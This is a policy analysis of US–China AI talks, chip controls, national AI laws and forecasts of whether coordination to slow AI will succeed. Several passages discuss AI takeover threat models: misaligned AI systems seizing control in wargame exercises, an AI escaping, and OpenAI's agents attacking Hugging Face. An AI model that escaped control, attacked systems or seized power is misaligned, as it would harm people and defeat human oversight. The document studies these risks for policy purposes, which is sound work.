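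Still, an honest message could be very valuable. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the American response depended on whether China or a rogue AI was to blame. A channel could help settle that question in hours, if the Americans believed what they heard. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has said later talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

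### The November meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods would go further than talking, since a Chinese laboratory could use an American test to find a danger in its own model. But neither country would have to run the tests, publish the results or hold back a model that failed.

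Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had suggested in September that this meeting would be the "next exchange" both governments had promised. If so, the first exchange of the new dialogue took place in a meeting that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

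The US-funded broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a more general account, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. The two leaders did put a different commitment in writing that day, issuing a joint declaration with President Putin that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

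On paper, then, the 2024 statement is the firmer of the two, although the 2026 understanding would cover far more weapons. The understanding's key words also need definitions. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision, and each government can decide for itself which actions are "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Both armed forces have reasons to rely more on AI. Liao says China's military wants it to act faster than its opponents, and the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

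If both sides kept to the understanding, it could reduce the risk of an accidental war, which is one route to catastrophe. It wouldn't affect how soon either country builds an AI system that people can't control. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

### Why neither has agreed to slow down

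Trump has given several reasons for refusing. After the September summit he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, and a country in front shouldn't open up its work to the one behind (full remarks in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After Shenzhen he said that he would accept reasonable rules, but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Hughes' *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" at the United Nations. He has also called concerns about AI safety a hoax. Bessent cites security, saying that hackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American developers to stay at the frontier.

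The argument based on the US lead is weaker than it sounds. If Trump's figures are right, the United States could pause for six months while China continued and still be six to twelve months ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide lead lets the leader take precautions. The argument is stronger if the lead is smaller than Trump thinks. On Amodei's lower estimate of six months, a six-month pause would erase that lead.

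An agreement would do less to address Trump's doubt that there is much danger. A leader who thinks the risk is small and the prize is huge doesn't want mutual restraint, even with inspectors in every Chinese data centre. New evidence of danger might change his mind. His tone had shifted somewhat by 20 November, when he announced "joint guardrails" with China. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But in the same week he said that "whoever wins SI wins".

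China's position is harder to determine because its leaders speak warmly about safety but say little about how fast AI should advance. Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. But when more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Under its latest five-year plan, China is to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

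Chinese officials' stated objection is about who makes the rules. They want the United Nations at the centre of what a foreign ministry spokesman called a "fairer and more equitable" system. Under that principle, China could reject limits drawn up by American companies or the US government and still call itself a supporter of AI safety. It could also accept limits written by a body it trusted, though no such proposal has yet tested whether it would.

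Each side also believes it is negotiating from strength. In May, Bessent said he didn't think there would be any talks on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports. If both governments expect to be in a better position next year, each has a reason to wait before offering anything.

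### Chips as an obstacle and a lever

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had been a way around the ban on buying the chips. The best chip China can buy is still Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, and that they are probably many years behind.

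China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China could also bring back its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Within one week, the American government restricted China's ability to develop AI and asked for China's help in managing the risks.

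The two policies can coexist, just as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while building weapons against each other. Supporters of the controls can argue that a larger lead gives the United States time to be careful, and that China has more reason to bargain when it is short of something only the United States and its allies can supply. Keeping chip-making in a few countries also makes verification easier.

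But the United States wastes much of that leverage by the way it uses the controls. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked as an incentive because any country could escape it by joining the treaty. Washington imposes the chip controls because China is a rival, and it has not offered to relax them if Chinese developers accept inspections or a limit on training, so China would not get more chips by holding back.

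The controls may also become less effective over time by their own doing. According to Asia Times, the common view in China is that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If China made its own advanced chips, it would have less to gain from a bargain and could hide the chips more easily. A policy of keeping China permanently behind would also keep it racing if followers race until they catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

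Fudan University scholars in Shanghai noted that the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, and expected the talks to centre on export controls and the governance of models. Having much the same officials handle both subjects could make it easier to exchange chips for restraint on AI. It could equally lead negotiators to concede AI safety measures in a dispute over tariffs and farm goods.

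### Laws that bind every competitor

A national law applies to every developer in the country on the same day, so it doesn't depend on trust between companies, and it avoids the antitrust problem.

The White House Accord's audits and board reviews are voluntary. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and a developer that hasn't signed has no obligations under the accord. A signatory that fails its audit may be embarrassed, but nobody has the legal power to stop it from training its next model.

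The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers must test models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. American companies have to comply if they want European customers. The Act has much less power over models that a company uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place.

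California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers part of that gap. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the annualised rate it had reached by July. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes broadly similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

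These laws mostly require developers to look for dangers and report them. Whether that is enough depends on how good the tests are. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later. They fear that official approval would become "safety-washing", with companies carrying on as before. They were criticizing Amodei's November proposal, but the objection applies to any law that relies on testing.

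The United States has no comparable federal law. In October, AI companies backed a draft that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that this is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported, and that the company should be judged by that record rather than by its chief executive's essays. Such a law would apply to every competitor at once, as advocates of coordination want, but it would require very little of them and prevent states from requiring more.

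Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the opposite. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. It is the only measure in the table at the start of this section that would limit development directly. It also raises the two hardest problems with a limit set by one country. The first is deciding when a system has surpassed human abilities, which is difficult because existing models already beat people at some tasks and fail at others. The second is that a ban in the United States would stop today's leading developers but no one in China, so its supporters need either a treaty or confidence that China is far enough behind.

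Casar was still urging Congress to act on 30 November. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, which may improve the chances of a ban. But Trump has two years left in office, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. A ban before 2029 therefore needs either many Republican votes or a change of mind by the president.

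### Britain's call for a global pact

Other governments have tried to bring the two AI powers into a wider agreement. In September, a group of countries led by Norway and Finland, and including Germany, Canada and Ireland, called for binding measures. Britain didn't join them. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that Britain could act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said Britain should have signed, and suggested that it hadn't partly to stay aligned with the United States, since Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models.

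On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
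- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. Britain's own summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham said waiting for it would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

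The Norwegian-led group asked for binding rules without the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Burnham is seeking an agreement that includes both, but the G20 works by consensus and can't compel its members, so Trump or Xi could weaken the text or refuse it. Britain has some influence of its own. It has threatened to legislate if developers don't give it full sight of new models, and it is offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which could give more governments an assessment of the risks that doesn't come from the companies.

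The last three guardrails would be compatible with AI development at any speed, but the first might not be. The AI Security Institute said in a letter published the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If governments required that proof before a developer could train a more powerful model, they would in effect be agreeing to a pause.

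## Estimates of the chance that coordination succeeds

Researchers and forecasters have estimated how likely governments and companies are to go further than this. Their estimates range from 1% to 75%, largely because they were forecasting different events over different periods. A treaty that only monitors AI is easier to agree on than a ten-year slowdown. The probability that either will happen also doesn't tell us how long it would last or how much danger would remain.

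### Five levels of effort

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from the danger that would remain. He describes five levels of effort to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Each level needs less political will than the one above it and gains less time for safety work:

| | Who makes the effort | Time gained | How they use it |
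|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| **Plan B** | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| **Plan C** | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of its own lead | Safety work, then a hurried handover of that work to AI systems |
| **Plan D** | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none | Getting what safety research it can out of the models with limited computing power |
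| **Plan E** | Almost nobody | None | Trying to build political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D, which is the closest to today's world, and 75% under Plan E. He has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19% because 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. The revision narrows the gap between Plans A and D from about 38 percentage points to about 26.

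These estimates are all conditional, so the gap between two of them isn't necessarily the effect of an agreement. A world that carries out Plan A probably also has competent governments, careful companies and clear evidence of danger, and these would lower the risk even without a treaty. The gap could also understate the effect, because governments may cooperate this closely only after a terrible scare, which is more likely in a world where AI is especially hard to control.

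Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on advancing Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the leaders and staff of AI companies. He doesn't recommend putting most effort into Plan A, despite its low risk. That advice makes sense only if a strong international agreement is unlikely or hard to influence.

### The odds of a ten-year slowdown

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed it that month in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to ban rapid recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Developers publish their research, which lets other companies and countries catch up. If the deal breaks down,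 each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began.

The authors recommend the scenario but don't expect it to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a lower range of 3% to 15%, depending on the author. The first range may be higher because it includes similar plans. One of the ranges may also be out of date, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate.

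Friedman reports that, in the authors' own analysis, the agreement would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3% to 15% chance of reaching it, that leaves a chance of about 2% to 8% that the two countries make the agreement and it still works a decade later.

Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. This is hard to reconcile with the 48%, because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under racing conditions. If every breakdown led back to a race, breakdowns alone would produce a risk of at least 24%. Perhaps many impaired agreements would still do some good, or perhaps his 15% assumes that the agreement holds, in which case the overall risk after signing could be as high as a third.

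The timing is also a problem. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is an even chance that it happens before the year the scenario's agreement begins.

### Whether both sides could accept the terms

Friedman thinks the scenario assumes away the hardest part. The United States and China can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sees whose research and who inspects military sites. Plan A gives China good reasons to sign by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman expects those same terms to make the plan unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but they can't persuade either side to accept terms it considers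 bad.

Friedman also doubts the authors' hope that more evidence of danger would persuade China. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI developed under foreign inspection. An American president who wanted Plan A would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the private owners of the data centres. The scenario allows about three years to go from prototypes to monitoring about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the inspection system as not started or behind schedule.

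Kokotajlo says that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has transformed things for a few years. Governments have often ended up doing the opposite of what they said they would do two years before. He also points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to close partners while continuing to spy on each other. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust anyone who says an agreement is impossible, and also a reason to distrust a range as narrow as 5% to 20%.

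Kokotajlo and Friedman are closer on how to begin. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, because other countries are more likely to believe a country that has already accepted burdens at home. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Both approaches delay a grand bargain, which makes it less likely to be in place before the AI systems it is meant to restrain are built.

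### Whether a slowdown would stay stable

The 48% chance of breakdown reflects judgements about both politics and technology. Tom Davidson explains the technological danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. During a long slowdown, researchers would learn of software techniques that could speed up AI development enormously, and the agreement would forbid their use. A country or company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. Davidson thinks a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

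The temptation to cheat would grow over time, because more companies and countries would acquire enough computing power to try. A government that did not want to cheat might do so anyway if it thought a rival was about to. If the agreement failed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than the one it had interrupted.

Kokotajlo proposes making the build-up of computing power reversible. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or build its own where the other could easily destroy them, for example with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would limit how much extra hardware a cheater could use, but people would still know the forbidden techniques. Friedman adds that such vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, or to destroy them after a false alarm.

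The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises, which provide a little evidence on stability. Roughly ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went better on average, but some still ended badly. In one, the two countries limited computing power without making research transparent. Safety work advanced slowly, a new administration dropped the limits after a couple of years, and misaligned AI systems took over. Kokotajlo thinks roughly two exercises ended this way.

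In three or four of the other games, an AI system escaped and the shock led countries to jointly shut down most data centres. At least one of those countries kept a small secret project running. The games don't provide a basis for estimating probabilities, because the same organisers set the starting conditions and most games began a few months before the automation of AI research. They do show how one of the main parties to an agreement could break it while it was still formally in force.

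### Forecasts of a treaty

Forecasts of a US–China treaty cover a much weaker kind of agreement than Plan A. Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict public events and receive scores for accuracy. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". The forecasts changed little over ten months:

| Date of the forecast | Treaty before 2030 | Treaty before 2035 |
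|---|---|---|
| **8 October 2024** | 20% | 30% |
| **4 July 2025** | 19% | 30% |
| **11 August 2025** | 16% | 25% |

The Metaculus forecast for 2040 was 37% in October 2024 and 40% in July 2025. More than half of that 40% is for the years after 2029, so someone who expects AI research to be fully automated by 2028 would find little reassurance in the forecast.

Most of the fall from 20% to 16% could be due to the passage of time rather than growing pessimism. If the chance of a treaty is the same every year, a forecast of 20% in October 2024 should drop to about 17% by August 2025 because less time remains. The fall from 30% to 25% for 2035 took only five weeks, so it needs another explanation. One may be the small number of forecasters. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* appears to list only 22 for the question, few enough that two or three people changing their minds could affect the forecast.

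The question's wording is also loose. A treaty that required governments to report large training runs would count, even if it slowed nobody down. The title refers to being "party" to a treaty, while the terms beneath it refer to signing one. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. If the same happened with an AI treaty, the answer would be yes under the terms and no under the title. The AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 wouldn't count under either, because it isn't a treaty and doesn't control or monitor development.

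In a separate contest, Metaculus asked forecasters how likely a US–China AI treaty was if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. The 11 participants gave it a 1% chance. No treaty followed, as they expected, but an easy question with so few participants is weak evidence of their judgement.

Averaging these figures with the estimates for Plan A would be a mistake. *AI 2040* gives up to 20% to a far more demanding agreement than the one to which Metaculus forecasters gave 16%. Its estimate has no 2030 deadline and came about a year after the Metaculus forecasts. Even so, anyone who accepts a 16% chance of any monitoring treaty before 2030 should give a full Plan A by then a much lower chance.

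### Forecasts of company pauses

Forecasters thought companies were even less likely to stop. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all ...* (2024), a Metaculus question, was about whether any of these companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs "above a certain size" for safety reasons. On 30 June 2025, the combined forecast of 85 people was 2.5%. The forecast was 10% on a related question about whether three or more leading developers would jointly commit to limiting their AI's capabilities by the same deadline.

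None of the three companies announced such a pause by the deadline, but OpenAI came close nine months later, when it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. A 2.5% chance over half a year is equivalent to about 5% over a full year, so anyone who used the forecast to predict 2026 would have been surprised. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

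OpenAI's pause may not have counted, however, because the company chose which models to pause by capability, and the Metaculus terms refer to size. Anthropic's six-week delay probably wouldn't count either, because it affects only one model. But the published terms set no minimum length for a pause, so a company could have settled the question with a token one-day stop to all its large runs.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the same outcome. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* stood at 12% with 57 traders in one snapshot and at 4% with 59 traders in a later one. Some of that drop was probably justified, because the deadline was getting closer. Still, a price that fell by two-thirds with almost the same number of traders shouldn't carry much weight.

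### Restrictions by one government

Forecasters are much more confident that at least one major government will restrict AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, with 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, also gave a median of 50% for 2030.

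Those who expected early action pointed to new EU powers and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to justify a ban. Those who expected it later argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the most capable models in the world. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, but it would have counted if the survey had covered access as well as release.

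One government can impose such a restriction alone, so it wouldn't count as coordination. The forecast matters for coordination mainly because domestic rules may come first, as Kokotajlo now recommends. It covers only the public release of models, not limits on training them or using them inside a company.

### How much risk forecasters see

The same panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at two speeds of development. By catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were:

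| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Advocates of pacing can reasonably cite the fivefold difference in the last two columns. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. But AI might advance slowly without any agreement, because it is technically difficult. A negotiated slowdown might reduce the risk by less, because developers would still know how to go faster, which is Davidson's worry.

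These figures are far below Greenblatt's. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since an AI takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. Most of it probably comes from disagreement about how hard advanced AI will be to control, which affects how much sacrifice an agreement seems to justify.

The panel also forecast the kind of smaller disaster that some hope would prompt governments to act. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031, which for the experts implies overall chances of roughly 31% and 16%. A strategy that depends on a warning of this size before 2031 would therefore probably fail. Panellists disagreed about whether smaller events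 would lead to protective laws before any disaster killed 10% of humanity.

### Public concern and political will

Greenblatt's plans differ in how much political will they assume, which is difficult to measure. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In another YouGov poll that June, 43% were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Both shares are large for a subject that few people discussed a few years earlier.

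Few of those people put AI first, though. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% mentioned AI. Pew's list of 24 national problems in February 2025 didn't include it. Politicians respond to issues that decide votes, so a president has little reason to risk a fight with a rich industry over a worry that people express only when a pollster brings it up.

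None of these questions was about slowing AI down. Someone can expect AI to harm society and still oppose a slowdown for fear of China, or want only rules on deepfakes. The polls also cover only Americans, so they don't measure political pressure in China, where the government is less exposed to public opinion. Widespread dislike of AI evidently doesn't mean that people expect a disaster soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, members of the public gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, well below the experts' 62%.

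People who work on AI have been more direct, notably in the employees' statement of July 2026. However, a petition records only those who agree and chose to sign, so it can't be read as a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what they expected to happen, not what they wanted. Even Scher and colleagues say the political will for their draft treaty doesn't yet exist.

### How far to trust the estimates

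Almost all of these estimates predate the most relevant events. Greenblatt's original figures and the Metaculus forecasts date from 2024 and 2025. The expert panel finished a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo spoke after the attack but before the September appeals for a slower pace, the new US–China dialogue and the companies' delays. Those events probably make a modest monitoring treaty more likely than it looked in 2025, since the two governments now have a forum for discussing one. They are weaker evidence for a long slowdown, which President Trump still rejects.

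The estimates are also not fully independent. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo worked on the same scenario, so their similar figures for the risk under Plan A (19% and 15%) don't come from two separate studies. Both also want governments to take AI takeover more seriously, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger of racing, but no reason to understate their recommended plan's chance of success.

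Even a well-run survey can mislead readers who misunderstand its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report from the panel because of how it had framed one question, in which members predicted other people's judgements. Such a prediction isn't the probability of an event, since someone certain that AI would advance moderately might still expect 20% of the panel to call its progress rapid.

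The forecasters also have little track record on this subject. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast for a treaty before 2025 was 1%, and no treaty followed. But with less than three months left, almost anyone would have given a similar answer. The harder forecasts, for 2030 and later, cannot be checked yet.

The outcome of negotiations may not show whose estimate was better. Suppose one researcher gives a strong agreement a 5% chance and another gives it 20%. If no agreement follows, the first had given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 80%, so it favours the first by only about 1.2 to 1. An agreement would favour the second by 4 to 1, but neither had thought it likely. Separating a 5% chance from a 20% one usually takes dozens of similar cases, and the United States and China will probably negotiate over superintelligence only a few times.

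## How much partial coordination is worth

Most forecasts of coordination are about whether it will happen. They don't estimate the value of partial success, such as a treaty that lasts two years instead of ten or a slowdown that only four of six companies join. That value depends on how much partial success would reduce the risk, what is at stake, and what people would lose by waiting.

One formula combines these. For each level of coordination, let Δp be the change in the probability of ending up at that level, and r the amount by which it lowers the risk compared with no coordination. V is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, and C is the expected cost of delay:

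Expected gain = V × (Δp<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + Δp<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + …) − C

Greenblatt originally put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under a strong international agreement (Plan A) and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort (Plan E). Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A cuts the total risk by 0.10 × (75 − 7), or 6.8 percentage points. With his revised figure of 19% for Plan A, the cut is 5.6 points.

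Small steps look surprisingly valuable on the same figures. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what safety work it can, and the risk is about 45%. Moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan D cuts the total risk by 3.0 points. Using the revised figure, moving ten points from Plan D to Plan A cuts it by only 2.6, and Plan A's ten-year treaty is much harder to get than a small safety team. This supports Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on the less ambitious plans, although Plan D doesn't require companies to coordinate.

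These gains are probably larger than the effect of an agreement alone, because a world that signs one is likely to be more careful in other ways too. If half the gap between Plans E and A came from such differences, the agreement would account for 3.4 of the 6.8 points.

### Three shapes of partial success

Negotiators often have to choose between a weak agreement they can get and a strong one they probably can't. The right choice depends on how the benefit grows with the amount of restraint. It may be zero until restraint passes some threshold, it may grow in proportion, or most of it may come with the first steps. Suppose full restraint would cut the risk by ten percentage points:

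| Share of full restraint achieved | Cut in risk if nothing helps below 80% | Cut if the benefit is proportionate | Cut if most of the benefit comes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| **50%** | 0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| **100%** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(The last column uses the square root of the share.)

If the negotiators hold out for full restraint, they have a 30% chance of getting it and otherwise get nothing, so holding out is worth 3 points on average. Settling for half is worth 0, 5 or 7.1 points, depending on how the benefit grows with restraint. They should hold out only if the benefit has a threshold that half restraint doesn't reach, which is the case where settling is worth 0.

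A threshold like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments is likely when the danger comes from the single most capable system, because one developer that keeps racing can create that danger even if the rest hold back. A delay can also have a threshold. If researchers need three years to finish a method of monitoring AI and the agreement collapses after two, the delay may achieve little.

The benefit of partial coordination is closer to proportional to the number of developers taking part when each developer is a separate source of danger. Suppose six companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 11.4%. If all six halve their own risk, the total falls to 5.9%. If only three do, it falls to 8.7%, which is about half the benefit.

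Limited coordination provides most of the benefit of full coordination if the least demanding precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft or reviewing a training run before it starts, account for most of the reduction in risk. Greenblatt's revised figures roughly fit this pattern, since more than half of the fall in risk between Plans E and A occurs between E and D.

The value of partial coordination probably depends on the danger. The risk of accidents inside companies falls roughly in proportion to the share of companies that take part. The risk of deliberate misuse may not, because a terrorist can turn to a sixth company's model if five companies' models refuse to help.

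### Time and what people do with it

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and halves with every three years of safety work. Six more weeks of work would cut it by about 0.5 percentage points, and two more years would cut it by about 7.4. The three-year figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The example also assumes that all frontier developers delay by six weeks or two years. If one company waits and its rivals don't, the risk falls by less.

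In this example, a delay lowers the risk only through the safety work done during it. If researchers worked at half speed during a two-year delay, perhaps because they had no new models to study, the reduction would shrink from 7.4 points to 4.1. If developers moved enough engineers to safety to double the pace of that work, the reduction would grow to 12.1. Companies could get the 7.4-point reduction without a delay by doubling their safety work for two years, provided that twice the effort produced twice the progress. It usually doesn't, because some research has to wait for the results of earlier research.

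The value of a delay also depends on which models researchers can study during it. This is why Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 but is worthwhile now. By the same reasoning, a year's delay could be worth even more once models are more capable, which is an argument for saving some of the delay for later.

### What people lose by waiting

If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive today and asks which choice gives them the most years of life.

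Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%. At a risk of x, their life expectancy would be (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any x below that threshold.

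The 97% limit depends almost entirely on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, whereas a temporary slowdown would mean launching later.

In Bostrom's later models, people can delay the launch while safety work reduces the risk. An average of 40 years left to live becomes a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. When the risk from AI is 20%, someone who dies before the launch loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so a year of waiting lowers a person's chance of that life by 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0 percentage points. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the same year lowers the risk by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only about eight months.

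Bostrom then adds other features of people's preferences one at a time. They may care less about the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, and value an extra year less if they already expect to live for centuries. For a starting risk of 20%, the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
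|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | None | None | 4 days |
| **10%** | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

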